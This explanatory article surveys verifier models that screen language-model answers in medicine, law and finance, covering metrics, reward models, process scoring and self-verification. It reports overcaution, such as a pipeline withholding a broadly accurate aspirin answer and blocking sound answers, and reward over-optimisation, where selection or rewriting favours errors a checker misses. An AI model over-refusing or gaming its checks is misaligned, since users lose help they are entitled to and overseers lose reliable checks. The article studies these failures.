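# Verifier models that check language-model answers before users see them in medicine, law and finance

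## What does a verifier model do between a language model and its user?

A verifier model assesses text that another model has written. Developers of medical, legal and financial software place one between a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) and its user. The language model is the generator, and its answer is a candidate answer until the user sees it. The verifier reads the candidate answer and returns a verdict or a score. Depending on the result, software then shows the answer, sends it back for revision, withholds it or passes it to a human professional.

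The idea of a verifier model comes from the grading of chatbots. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how evaluators used to choose between expert assessments, which were thorough but too expensive to use at scale, and automatic scores, which were cheap but missed most of the meaning because they counted the words an answer shared with a reference text. Instructing a general language model to do the grading offered a possible way to avoid this trade-off, and researchers call a model used like this a judge. A reward model does a similar job, but its developers train it to give answers a numerical score, usually from examples of which answers people preferred. Researchers also use the terms grader, critic and examiner, often for the same thing.

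### One question and four outcomes

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot pipeline for handling health questions, such as whether a woman who is six months pregnant can take aspirin. A small language model first sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If the patient has left out something important, the system asks her multiple-choice questions. It uses this information to write instructions for the generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In this case, it instructs the generator not to prescribe. The generator then writes a draft.

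Two checkers, both running on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, then score the draft. One rates the clinical danger of the advice from 1 (minimal) to 5 (life-threatening). The other rates, also from 1 to 5, the risk that the draft contains invented facts or faulty reasoning. The software releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise the draft goes back to the generator with the checkers' objections, for up to three rounds. If it still fails, the system withholds it and tells the patient to consult a professional. The procedure also allows for escalating a case to a human, although no clinician takes part in the system as built. The system takes about 14 seconds per question on average.

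The aspirin case shows how much the result depends on what counts as a fault. Without the pipeline, GPT-4o-mini told the patient to ask her doctor, and added that low-dose aspirin may suit women at risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) while regular or high doses are usually unwise. Nasarian and colleagues give this answer a danger score of 4. The answer their system released mentions benefits and risks only in general terms and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. Yet the guidelines they cite recommend aspirin for patients with particular risk factors, so the rejected answer was broadly accurate. They object that it gave advice on a drug without knowing the patient. A pharmacist might well have preferred the rejected answer, and Nasarian and colleagues list excessive caution among their system's weaknesses.

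Some verifiers see only the question and the draft answer. Others also receive a patient's record, a drug label, a reference answer already established as correct, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A verifier of visit notes, for instance, can compare the note with the transcript of the visit. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a preset rule can test dose arithmetic, and that a judge model is worth using only where the check requires interpretation.

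### The same models in other jobs

Much of the published evidence on verifiers comes from work in which no user was waiting for an answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues group the uses of verifiers by how the score is used. It can inform people about how a system performs. It can also shape the system's output, by blocking or revising a text or by deciding which cases a clinician reads. Or it can be used to train the generator. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, find judge models used in all three ways, and also in search, where they select the documents that a generator will read.

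A verifier's mistakes are easiest to tolerate in offline grading, where they distort an average that can be corrected afterwards. A mistake about whether to release an answer affects an individual. A hospital might, for example, have a judge model score last month's notes without changing any of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes clinical judges as promising mainly for this kind of routine monitoring, as a supplement to clinicians' review on a scale that clinicians cannot manage.

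In training, the verifier's score determines which of the generator's habits the learning procedure strengthens. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI does not simply release its training checks as a code reviewer. During training, OpenAI wants to catch as many mistakes as possible, tolerates false alarms, and can give the checker extra information about the task. But programmers bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the deployed version has to meet a stricter standard. The chance that a comment is right times the loss it prevents must exceed the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm.

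That reasoning does not fully apply to medicine. A programmer can read a bad comment and dismiss it, but a patient cannot judge an answer that never arrives, and may be unable to tell when an answer that does arrive is wrong. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who handles the stopped answers and how serious a missed error would be.

### Why professional answers are harder to check

People who ask a chatbot about a drug interaction or a filing deadline usually don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the reply. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) observes that language models' output often looks coherent and plausible when it is wrong. Verifiers can also miss plausible errors. In Nasarian and colleagues' pipeline, the checker for invented facts reliably identified fabricated mechanisms and unsupported claims, but it was less sensitive to false statements that fitted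 their context well.

Patients leave out details that a clinician would ask for, and they tend to trust a machine's answers. Medical training only partly protects against misplaced trust. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Expert judgments are the scarcest resource in building a verifier, and without them nobody can train one with confidence or measure how well it works. Medicine has managed large labelling projects before. One model that detects eye disease learned from 128,175 graded retinal photographs, and its developers tested it against the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists. Each photograph had one agreed answer, but a paragraph of advice has no single correct version, so a clinician must check it against the evidence. There is also a lot of text to check,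 since one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

Even simple material takes a long time to label. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, estimate that annotating five language models' feedback on 366 faulty programs from high-school exercises took 200 person-hours. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, of which 13 had no expert validation and the rest relied on a median of three experts. Many of the figures for medical verifiers therefore depend on the opinions of very few people.

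### Measuring a check

Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the verifier flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it lets through. Both describe only the verifier, so a hospital or law firm also needs to know how often the generator makes errors to predict how the system will perform in use. Block precision is the share of blocked answers that are faulty, and it measures how much of the staff's attention goes to real problems. The residual error rate is the share of released answers that are still faulty, and it measures users' exposure to errors. Coverage is the range of serious errors that a check can detect at all, given the verifier's knowledge, inputs and criteria.

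Papers differ in which class they call "positive", so readers need to check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct answer as positive, so "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and "specificity" is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Jain and colleagues do the same. They report true positive rates above 96% and true negative rates typically below 25%, meaning that their judges approved nearly all the valid feedback but typically caught fewer than a quarter of the mistakes. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test of models that look for invented references, counts the faulty item as positive. It also uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of items on which a tool gives any verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask researchers to print the full two-by-two table and state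 the positive class.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that table. In Jain and colleagues' study, only about 7.5% of the feedback that experts labelled was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are seriously wrong, and the verifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The verifier blocks 40 of the 50 faulty answers and misses 10. It also wrongly blocks 95 of the 950 sound answers and releases the other 855. Of the 135 answers it blocks, 40 are faulty, so its block precision is about 30%. Users receive 865 answers, 10 of them faulty, so the residual error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

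In general, if *p* is the share of faulty answers before the check, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

- block precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))
- residual error rate = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Keeping the same verifier and changing only the number of faulty answers gives these results:

| Faulty answers per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound answers stopped | Block precision | Residual error rate |
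|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

When a language model makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged verifier's stops are false alarms. False alarms come from correct answers, and the number of correct answers hardly changes as errors become rarer. At 10 errors per 1,000 answers, about twelve of every thirteen stops are false alarms. Users are safer, but the verifier becomes more annoying to the staff who run it, and they may check less carefully if they keep finding nothing wrong.

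Kim and colleagues measured this effect on bibliography entries. They assume that 2% of references are invented, which they consider realistic for academic venues. At that rate, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent tools, about 16%. It caught 48% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% and wrongly flagged 15%. By the formulas above, its precision is lower, about 11%, but its residual error rate is also lower, about 0.2% compared with 1.1% for Gemini. An editor short of reviewers might therefore choose Gemini, while a law firm about to file a brief should probably choose Claude.

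The calculations assume that an answer is not revised after the verifier stops it. When the generator does revise it, the verifier checks the new draft and may miss an error this time. Rewriting until the score passes can even favour errors that the verifier overlooks. Measuring the error rate among released answers therefore requires correctness labels that don't come from the verifier. Nasarian and colleagues report that 99.5% of answers on one test of medical falsehoods were fit for release, but the scores behind that figure come from the pipeline's own checkers, so the number of released answers that were wrong is unknown. On the same test, the checker for invented facts would rank a false answer as riskier than a true one only about 77% of the time.

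Offline grading avoids part of this difficulty. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of sound answers with a classical correction, which adds the sensitivity (the share of faulty answers flagged) to the share of answers that passed, subtracts 1, and divides the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 gives 0.95, the true share of sound answers. The formula recovers the average exactly but doesn't identify the ten faulty answers among the 865 that passed.

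### Missed by chance or out of reach

The verifier may have been capable of catching each of those ten errors but failed to do so, or it may have lacked the knowledge, inputs or criteria to catch any of them.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested how missing inputs affect a judge. The study copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated health-record system and planted one error in each copy, for example by deleting a required laboratory check before a drug order. The final answer often stayed the same, word for word, so a judge given only the task and that answer could not distinguish the faulty run from the correct one, however capable it was. Six judges with only this information flagged runs with such hidden faults no more often than the correct originals, of which they flagged 56%. Their sensitivity alone would have made them look moderately useful.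 When the judges were also given the agent's actions and the data returned from the record, they flagged these faulty runs about 81 percentage points more often than the originals.

A judge model can also miss an error because its criteria don't cover it. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a visit note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge whose rubric has no item on follow-up instructions may pass the note, and tuning it to apply its existing items more consistently will not add the missing item.

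The two kinds of missed error need different remedies. If the ten errors got through by chance, a second, independent check with the same sensitivity should catch about eight of them. If they all lie outside the verifier's coverage, a second check by the same model with the same inputs and criteria will miss all ten. Escalation will miss them too, because the verifier refers only answers in which it detects a problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to read a random sample of the answers that passed. At a residual error rate of 1.2%, a clinician would have to read about 87 released answers to find one faulty answer.

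## How does a verifier turn an answer into a verdict?

Some verifiers apply a fixed rule, some are language models that write a verdict in words, and others return only a number. This method limits which errors a verifier can catch and determines what its output means. A high score may mean an answer is probably correct, or only that people would prefer it to the alternatives.

### Fixed rules and instructed judges

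A deterministic rule takes structured values, such as a drug, a dose and a patient's weight, compares them with a limit, and returns pass or fail. It always gives the same result for the same input. When many rules interact, a program called a solver can check every combination of inputs. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) describes such a check of a guideline for feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days. The solver proved that the encoded rules sent no high-risk infant home in any of 1,696 combinations of age and test results. When the encoding left out one blood-count criterion, the solver found a counterexample in which the faulty rules sent home a 22-day-old with a high count.

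The same work compares several checkers on 832 artificial sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violated a safety requirement. The solver found all 612 without a false alarm, in about 3 milliseconds per rule set. A leading language model acting as a judge did equally well, but it took about 6 seconds and gave no proof that a rule set was safe. The small open model Qwen3-8B found 602 and made 17 wrong decisions.

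Before a program can check a dose in a chatbot's written advice, something has to extract the drug, the dose and the patient's weight from the text. The rule that checks the dose cannot detect an extraction error. The result can also be wrong if the dose limit in the rule is wrong.

An instructed judge can read the paragraph directly. Gu and colleagues write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text to assess, C is the instruction with any background material, and ⊕ joins the two. P is the language model, which generates the evaluation E piece by piece. Depending on the instruction, the evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from a list.

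Judge models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they score one. A release check usually has only one answer to assess, so it can't easily use comparison. Comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is good, although some instructions let the judge model declare both answers bad. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can change the verdict.

### What a reward model's score means

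A reward model reads a question and a candidate answer and returns a score, *r*. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the model's score, w is the answer the person chose and l is the one they rejected. This quantity is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

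The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant *c* to both doesn't change the result: (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the constant can even differ between questions without affecting any predicted preference. The comparisons therefore cannot determine what a score of zero means.

Suppose a client must file an appeal by 30 June and a chatbot drafts three answers, all giving a later date. A lawyer comparing them in pairs might prefer the one that is least late. A reward model could represent those preferences with either column of scores:

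| Deadline in the candidate answer | Score | Same score minus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | 2 | −3 |
| 31 July | 1 | −4 |
| 30 September | −1 | −6 |

Both columns give a 73% chance that the lawyer prefers 14 July to 31 July, and a 95% chance that they prefer 14 July to 30 September. A client who relied on any of the three answers would miss the deadline, but a rule that releases any answer scoring above zero would let through two of them with the first column and none with the second.

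A trained reward model gives each answer a definite score, so developers can look for a cut-off that works on test cases. But the cut-off may not work on other questions, because a wrong answer to one question can score higher than a right answer to another, and the training method doesn't prevent this.

Preferences also combine different reasons for liking an answer. Zhao gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, so the model has to infer this from many other comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single number merges safety, helpfulness and accuracy, and that reward models tend to favour long answers.

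### From a ranking to a release decision

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, a small function that converts scores into probabilities, wherever a preference score controls a safety decision. To fit it, developers need answers that experts have marked right or wrong. If 70% of the answers scoring about 2 were right, the function converts a score of 2 into 70%. The function can be accurate on average and still mislead on a particular question, because the zero point may shift between questions. If the reward model scores every answer about appeal deadlines too high, the function will overrate all three wrong dates.

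Another remedy changes the preference data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject every candidate. The score of an answer then has a fixed meaning:

R(a) = log P(annotator chooses a) − log P(annotator rejects all)

A positive score means that an annotator would be more likely to choose the answer than to reject the whole set. A lawyer who knew the deadline would reject all three dates, and training on that decision would lower all three scores. Rho and Lee tested the idea on text with film-review sentiment, where a version tuned for reliability accepted 70% fewer inadequate answers than ordinary selection. The scores still depend on the annotator's standard, however, and an annotator who didn't know the deadline might have found 14 July acceptable.

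An outcome reward model avoids this problem by learning from answers marked right or wrong. The method comes from mathematics, where software can compare a solution's final answer with a known result. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021) as an early example. The model reads the question and the whole solution and returns a number *f* between 0 and 1. Training minimises −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)], where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All three late deadlines would have y = 0, so training would push their scores towards zero. The output estimates the probability that the answer is right, which is much closer to what is needed to decide whether to release it.

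The estimate can still be poor on unfamiliar material. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from older, weaker generators, then tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics questions, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer generators' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points. A hospital that upgrades its chatbot therefore can't assume that earlier measurements of its verifier's accuracy still hold.

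Correctness labels also require someone to know the right answer. That is easy for exam questions where the correct option is already marked, and most of the evidence on trained verifiers in medicine, law and finance comes from such questions.

### Scoring each step

A right final answer can rest on faulty reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a step-by-step diagnosis that includes an invented laboratory result, relies on it in later steps, and still identifies the correct tumour. A verifier that checks only the conclusion could pass this answer.

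A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and gives each step its own score, according to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). Software then combines the scores, often by taking the lowest, so one bad step gives the whole answer a low score. Lightman and colleagues trained process models for mathematics on steps that people had labeled individually, and these models outperformed outcome models. Lee and colleagues reproduced that result, also in mathematics.

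The advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues tested 14 subjects, including law and health. Process models that return only a number did no better than outcome models that also return only a number. Long solutions are part of the reason. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 45% of sound thirty-step ones. Lee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a process model's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The corresponding bound for an outcome model does not depend on length.

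Process models also handle solutions that recover from a mistake poorly. Training usually treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong, yet Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the mathematics solutions they examined contained a wrong step and still reached the correct answer. Whether a verifier should reject these solutions depends on what the user will see. Rejecting them discards correct answers if the software displays only the final option, but if a doctor will read the reasoning, an invented laboratory result is a serious fault even when the diagnosis is right.

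Zheng and colleagues built their medical test around faults of the second kind. They had language models insert errors into worked solutions to exam-style and case-based questions. The 14 types of error included a changed number, a missing safety check and an ignored detail about the patient. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. The test contains 6,500 questions, each with a sound and a faulty solution, and labels for 113,910 steps. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, on 6,870 other questions.

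This small model caught 75.7% of the faulty steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used as an instructed judge, caught slightly more, 79.0%, but raised many more false alarms. The small model flagged the first error in 92.3% of faulty solutions and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of sound ones. If software stopped every solution with a flagged step, its sensitivity would be at least 92% and its specificity 98%. These high figures come from tests on planted errors of the kinds the model had trained on, and faulty solutions averaged more than three wrong steps each. Naturally occurring errors may be rarer within an answer and harder to spot.

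The results also varied greatly by type of error, with the model catching 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. An altered number appears in the answer, but catching an omission requires knowing what should have been there. Adding solutions with missing safety checks to the training data raised the share of such errors caught by about 20 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 1.6 points. Skill in checking mathematics did not transfer well, and the best process model trained on mathematics caught only 31.7% of the faulty medical steps.

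In finance, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-PRM*, labelled reasoning steps without asking experts to mark each one. They started with 3,000 worked solutions to questions from a Chinese financial benchmark that includes expert explanations. A language model continued the solution from each step eight times, and the step's first score was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Judge models gave two more scores, one for the quality of the reasoning and one for agreement with the right answer and the expert explanation. The researchers labelled a step "correct" if the weighted average of its three scores was above 0.5.

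Zhu and colleagues also label each solution as a whole. A solution gets 1 point for a right final answer and up to 1.5 more in proportion to the share of relevant financial concepts it mentions. It passes with more than 1.25 points, so a solution with the wrong answer passes if it mentions more than five-sixths of the concepts. The resulting score may be useful for ranking, but a bank should not read it as the probability that an answer is right.

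### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A generative verifier writes an analysis of the answer before giving its verdict. An ordinary judge can do this when instructed, but researchers also train models for the task. Lee and colleagues asked a large model to write analyses of solutions whose correctness they already knew, kept those that ended in the right verdict, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. The trained model writes an analysis, then assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), averaged over ten separately written analyses.

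In the 14-subject comparison, generative models that judged the whole solution were the most reliable of the four types, and those that went through it step by step did worst. Lee and colleagues attribute the step-by-step result partly to filtering of the training data, which removed many long solutions because the larger model often disagreed with their step labels. On separate medical and legal exams, both generative types clearly beat the scoring models, which return only a number. Both are also much slower. A generative model took 0.057 seconds to judge a whole solution, more than 100 times as long as a scoring model, although a user would hardly notice the delay.

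In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier by trial and error instead of imitation. The verifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, can search medical literature while it writes. It attempted eight verifications for each training example and earned a reward when its verdict matched the known label and its output followed the required format. They discarded examples on which all eight attempts earned the same reward, because equal rewards don't show which attempts were better.

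Unlike a score alone, the analysis gives a clinician an argument to check. But the reward depended on the verdict and the format, so a wrong argument for the right verdict received the same reward as a sound one. Zhang and colleagues warn that judge models can write plausible but false critiques.

### Picking the best of several answers

Software can have the generator produce several answers and show the one with the highest score, instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. This is called best-of-n selection, where *n* is the number of candidates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for any generator and any *n*, no reward model does better at this than one that ranks every pair of answers correctly.

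Reward models make ranking errors, and picking the top-scoring answer can favor one that the model overrates. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that is badly overrated. Suppose one candidate in 100 cites an invented court ruling so convincingly that the reward model scores it above every correct answer. The user's chance of seeing such an answer is 1% with one candidate, about 28% with 32 and about 63% with 100.

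Reward over-optimisation occurs when selecting answers more aggressively by a reward model's score stops improving them or makes them worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As they selected more aggressively, those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

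The same problem arises when developers train a generator on reward scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Zhao shows that, ideally, this training gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty. With a large β, the generator changes little. As β approaches zero, it produces only the highest-scoring answers and becomes as exposed to scoring errors as best-of-n with a very large pool.

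Selection can fail even with moderate numbers of candidates. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports 70 tests of best-of-32, using 14 scoring methods on five sets of questions with known answers. One of the methods scored answers by length alone. In 30 of the tests, the top-scoring answer was right less often than the answer in one fixed position, such as always the seventh. The comparison is slightly unfair because the fixed position was chosen in hindsight as the most accurate of the 32. Still, position carries no information about quality, so a useful verifier ought to beat it comfortably.

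Rho and Lee found a related problem on difficult requests, where ordinary best-of-n chose an answer below the required standard more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with one. Their alternative generates candidates in small batches, stops when one passes the threshold, and can refer the user to a person if none does.

For questions with a fixed set of options, majority voting is a strong competitor. The software counts the final answers and returns the most common, without any verifier. An overrated answer wins a vote only if many candidates share its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with up to 32 candidates per question. In the last column, their verifier first removed the candidates it judged wrong, and the rest then voted:

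| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Vote among approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The verifier works better as a filter before a vote than as the sole basis for choosing. Zheng and colleagues also found that, with 64 candidates, choosing by their process model's scores alone did worse than a plain vote in five of six settings. Weighting the votes by those scores beat the plain vote in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

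The verifier also adds less when the generator is stronger. Filtering before the vote gained 8.9 points over a plain vote with Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.7 with Qwen2.5-32B. In the same study, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.3% without a verifier. A developer who wants more correct answers may therefore gain more from using a better generator than from adding a verifier to a weak one.

The legal results are similar. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè, 2025) tested seven reward models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. It compared voting with best-of-n and with a tree search, in which a process reward model scores partial solutions and the software continues the promising ones. Verifiers without specialist legal training improved on voting by about 1.4% on average for the smallest generator and did not help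 the two larger ones. A large reward model trained partly on American and British legal data did better. Its relative gain over voting was 4.5% for the generator with 3 billion parameters, 2.2% for the one with 8 billion and 1.2% for the one with 70 billion.

Romano and colleagues also found that process models beat outcome models of similar size, contrary to Lee and colleagues. The two studies are hard to compare because Lee and colleagues trained every type of verifier from the same base models on the same questions, whereas Romano and colleagues used existing models with different training data, some of it general preference data. The advantage Romano and colleagues found may therefore reflect the training data more than the scoring of steps.

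In finance, Zhu and colleagues' specialist model beat voting by about 5 percentage points with 16 candidate answers, on questions from the same benchmark as its training data. A process model of similar size trained on mathematics gained less and less from additional candidates and eventually fell behind voting. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but the model may also have fallen behind because voting tends to improve with more candidates.

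In law, verifiers helped most clearly on an exam with 32 options per question, where the correct answer often fails to win a vote. With the largest generator, best-of-n beat voting by 10.2% and tree search beat it by 12.4%, again in relative terms. Yet in Romano and colleagues' tuning runs on this exam, tree search got at most 22.6% of the questions right, so software that always showed the winning candidate would have given a wrong answer more than three times out of four.

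Most professional questions aren't multiple choice. Two sound paragraphs of legal advice may have almost no sentences in common, so software can't count identical answers. Best-of-n still works on free text, but without a vote to reduce the effect of the verifier's errors.

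## Can a model find the mistakes in its own answer?

The cheapest way to verify an answer is to have the model that wrote it check it. Self-verification needs no labelled training data or second supplier, and it works on free text as well as multiple-choice questions. Developers use several methods, which expose different errors.

### Four procedures and a wrong dose

Suppose a drug's single dose for children is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and its daily maximum is 60 mg per kilogram. A parent asks how much to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The right answer is 300 mg, but the draft says 1,200 mg, which is the maximum for a whole day. The generator may have mixed up two figures it usually gets right, or it may give 60 mg per kilogram as the single dose every time.

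The simplest method is to ask the model to review its own answer. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer exam questions with written reasoning. They then sent the question, answer and reasoning back to the same model and told it to act as a critical reviewer, looking for factual errors and flawed logic. The model either approved the answer, which ended the process, or wrote new reasoning and a new answer for another review, up to ten times. A review can catch any mistake the model recognizes on a second reading, such as a multiplication error or a dose that contradicts the draft's own reasoning.

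Sampling tests whether the answer is stable. The software asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. If the doses are 300, 1,200, 300 and 600 mg, the model is probably guessing, and the software can withhold the answer. If every answer is 1,200 mg and that dose is wrong, it will still look reliable.

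Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake self-consistent if 15 extra samples all repeat it. They tested a standard measure of disagreement between samples on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The measure ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 82–92% of the time when the errors were unstable, meaning the samples did not all repeat them, but only 36–54% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is roughly chance. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but no fewer self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their remaining errors is the kind that sampling misses.

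Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced a third procedure, chain-of-verification, in 2023. The model breaks its draft into factual claims, writes a check question about each one, answers the questions, and revises the draft where the answers disagree with it. In the dosage example, it might ask separately for the single dose per kilogram and the daily maximum, which would expose a mix-up between two figures the model can recall correctly. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes a version that compares each claim with available evidence, so it does not rely only on what the model has learned.

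The model can also answer the question again from scratch and compare the result with the draft. When a model checks its own work, this amounts to sampling one more answer. If it has learned the wrong single dose for a drug, it will probably repeat the mistake in the new answer, the check questions and the review, so all four procedures are likely to miss it.

### Is checking easier than writing?

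Self-verification assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, argue that a model can improve its own output only if it is better at choosing among its earlier answers than at writing them. They found that models were not reliably better at choosing.

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. In one kind of logic puzzle, the solver must find a set of true and false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding such a set may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own solutions to these puzzles without outside help. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed a correct solution to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases.

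Some professional work resembles these puzzles. A model can check whether a column of figures adds up, or whether a dose exceeds a limit stated in the question. But to check that 15 mg per kilogram is the right figure, it needs the same knowledge it needed to write the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this pattern across 37 openly available models and nine sets of questions. Verification improved results more in mathematics and logic than on questions that depended on recalling facts.

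*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) removed the need to recall facts by asking two models questions about a passage that contained all the necessary information. Each model then judged its own answers. On three of the four sets of questions, a model's answers were right more often than its judgments of them. The exception was MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts.

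If the accuracy figures cover all the answers, approving every answer would have been more accurate than the models' judgments on these three sets. Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. When judging, the models gave the passage only a fifth to a third of the weight they gave it when answering, and they gave the candidate answer hardly any. Further training on answering made the models approve too many answers, and training on judging made their own answers worse.

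*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models from several families were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving problems themselves, across multiple-choice, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. In medicine, such an error could be a single wrong number in otherwise sound dosage advice.

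Choosing among its own drafts is also hard for a model. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Arihant Jain had models write eight solutions to each of 86 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one for only 41.9%.

### When the judge answers first

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied whether models that answer well also judge well. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks, then judged answers to the same questions from three other, generally weaker models. Self-verification depends on this ability to judge answers, though the study didn't test models on their own answers.

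Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to be better judges overall, but the link was weak on individual questions. Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging someone else's answer to it correctly, after allowing for whether the judged answer was right. A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Across eleven models and three sets of questions, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 results and never above 0.5.

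Leniency probably explains much of this. On a broad set of exam questions, the share of answers the judges approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge that approves nearly everything will be accurate on correct answers and inaccurate on incorrect ones, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

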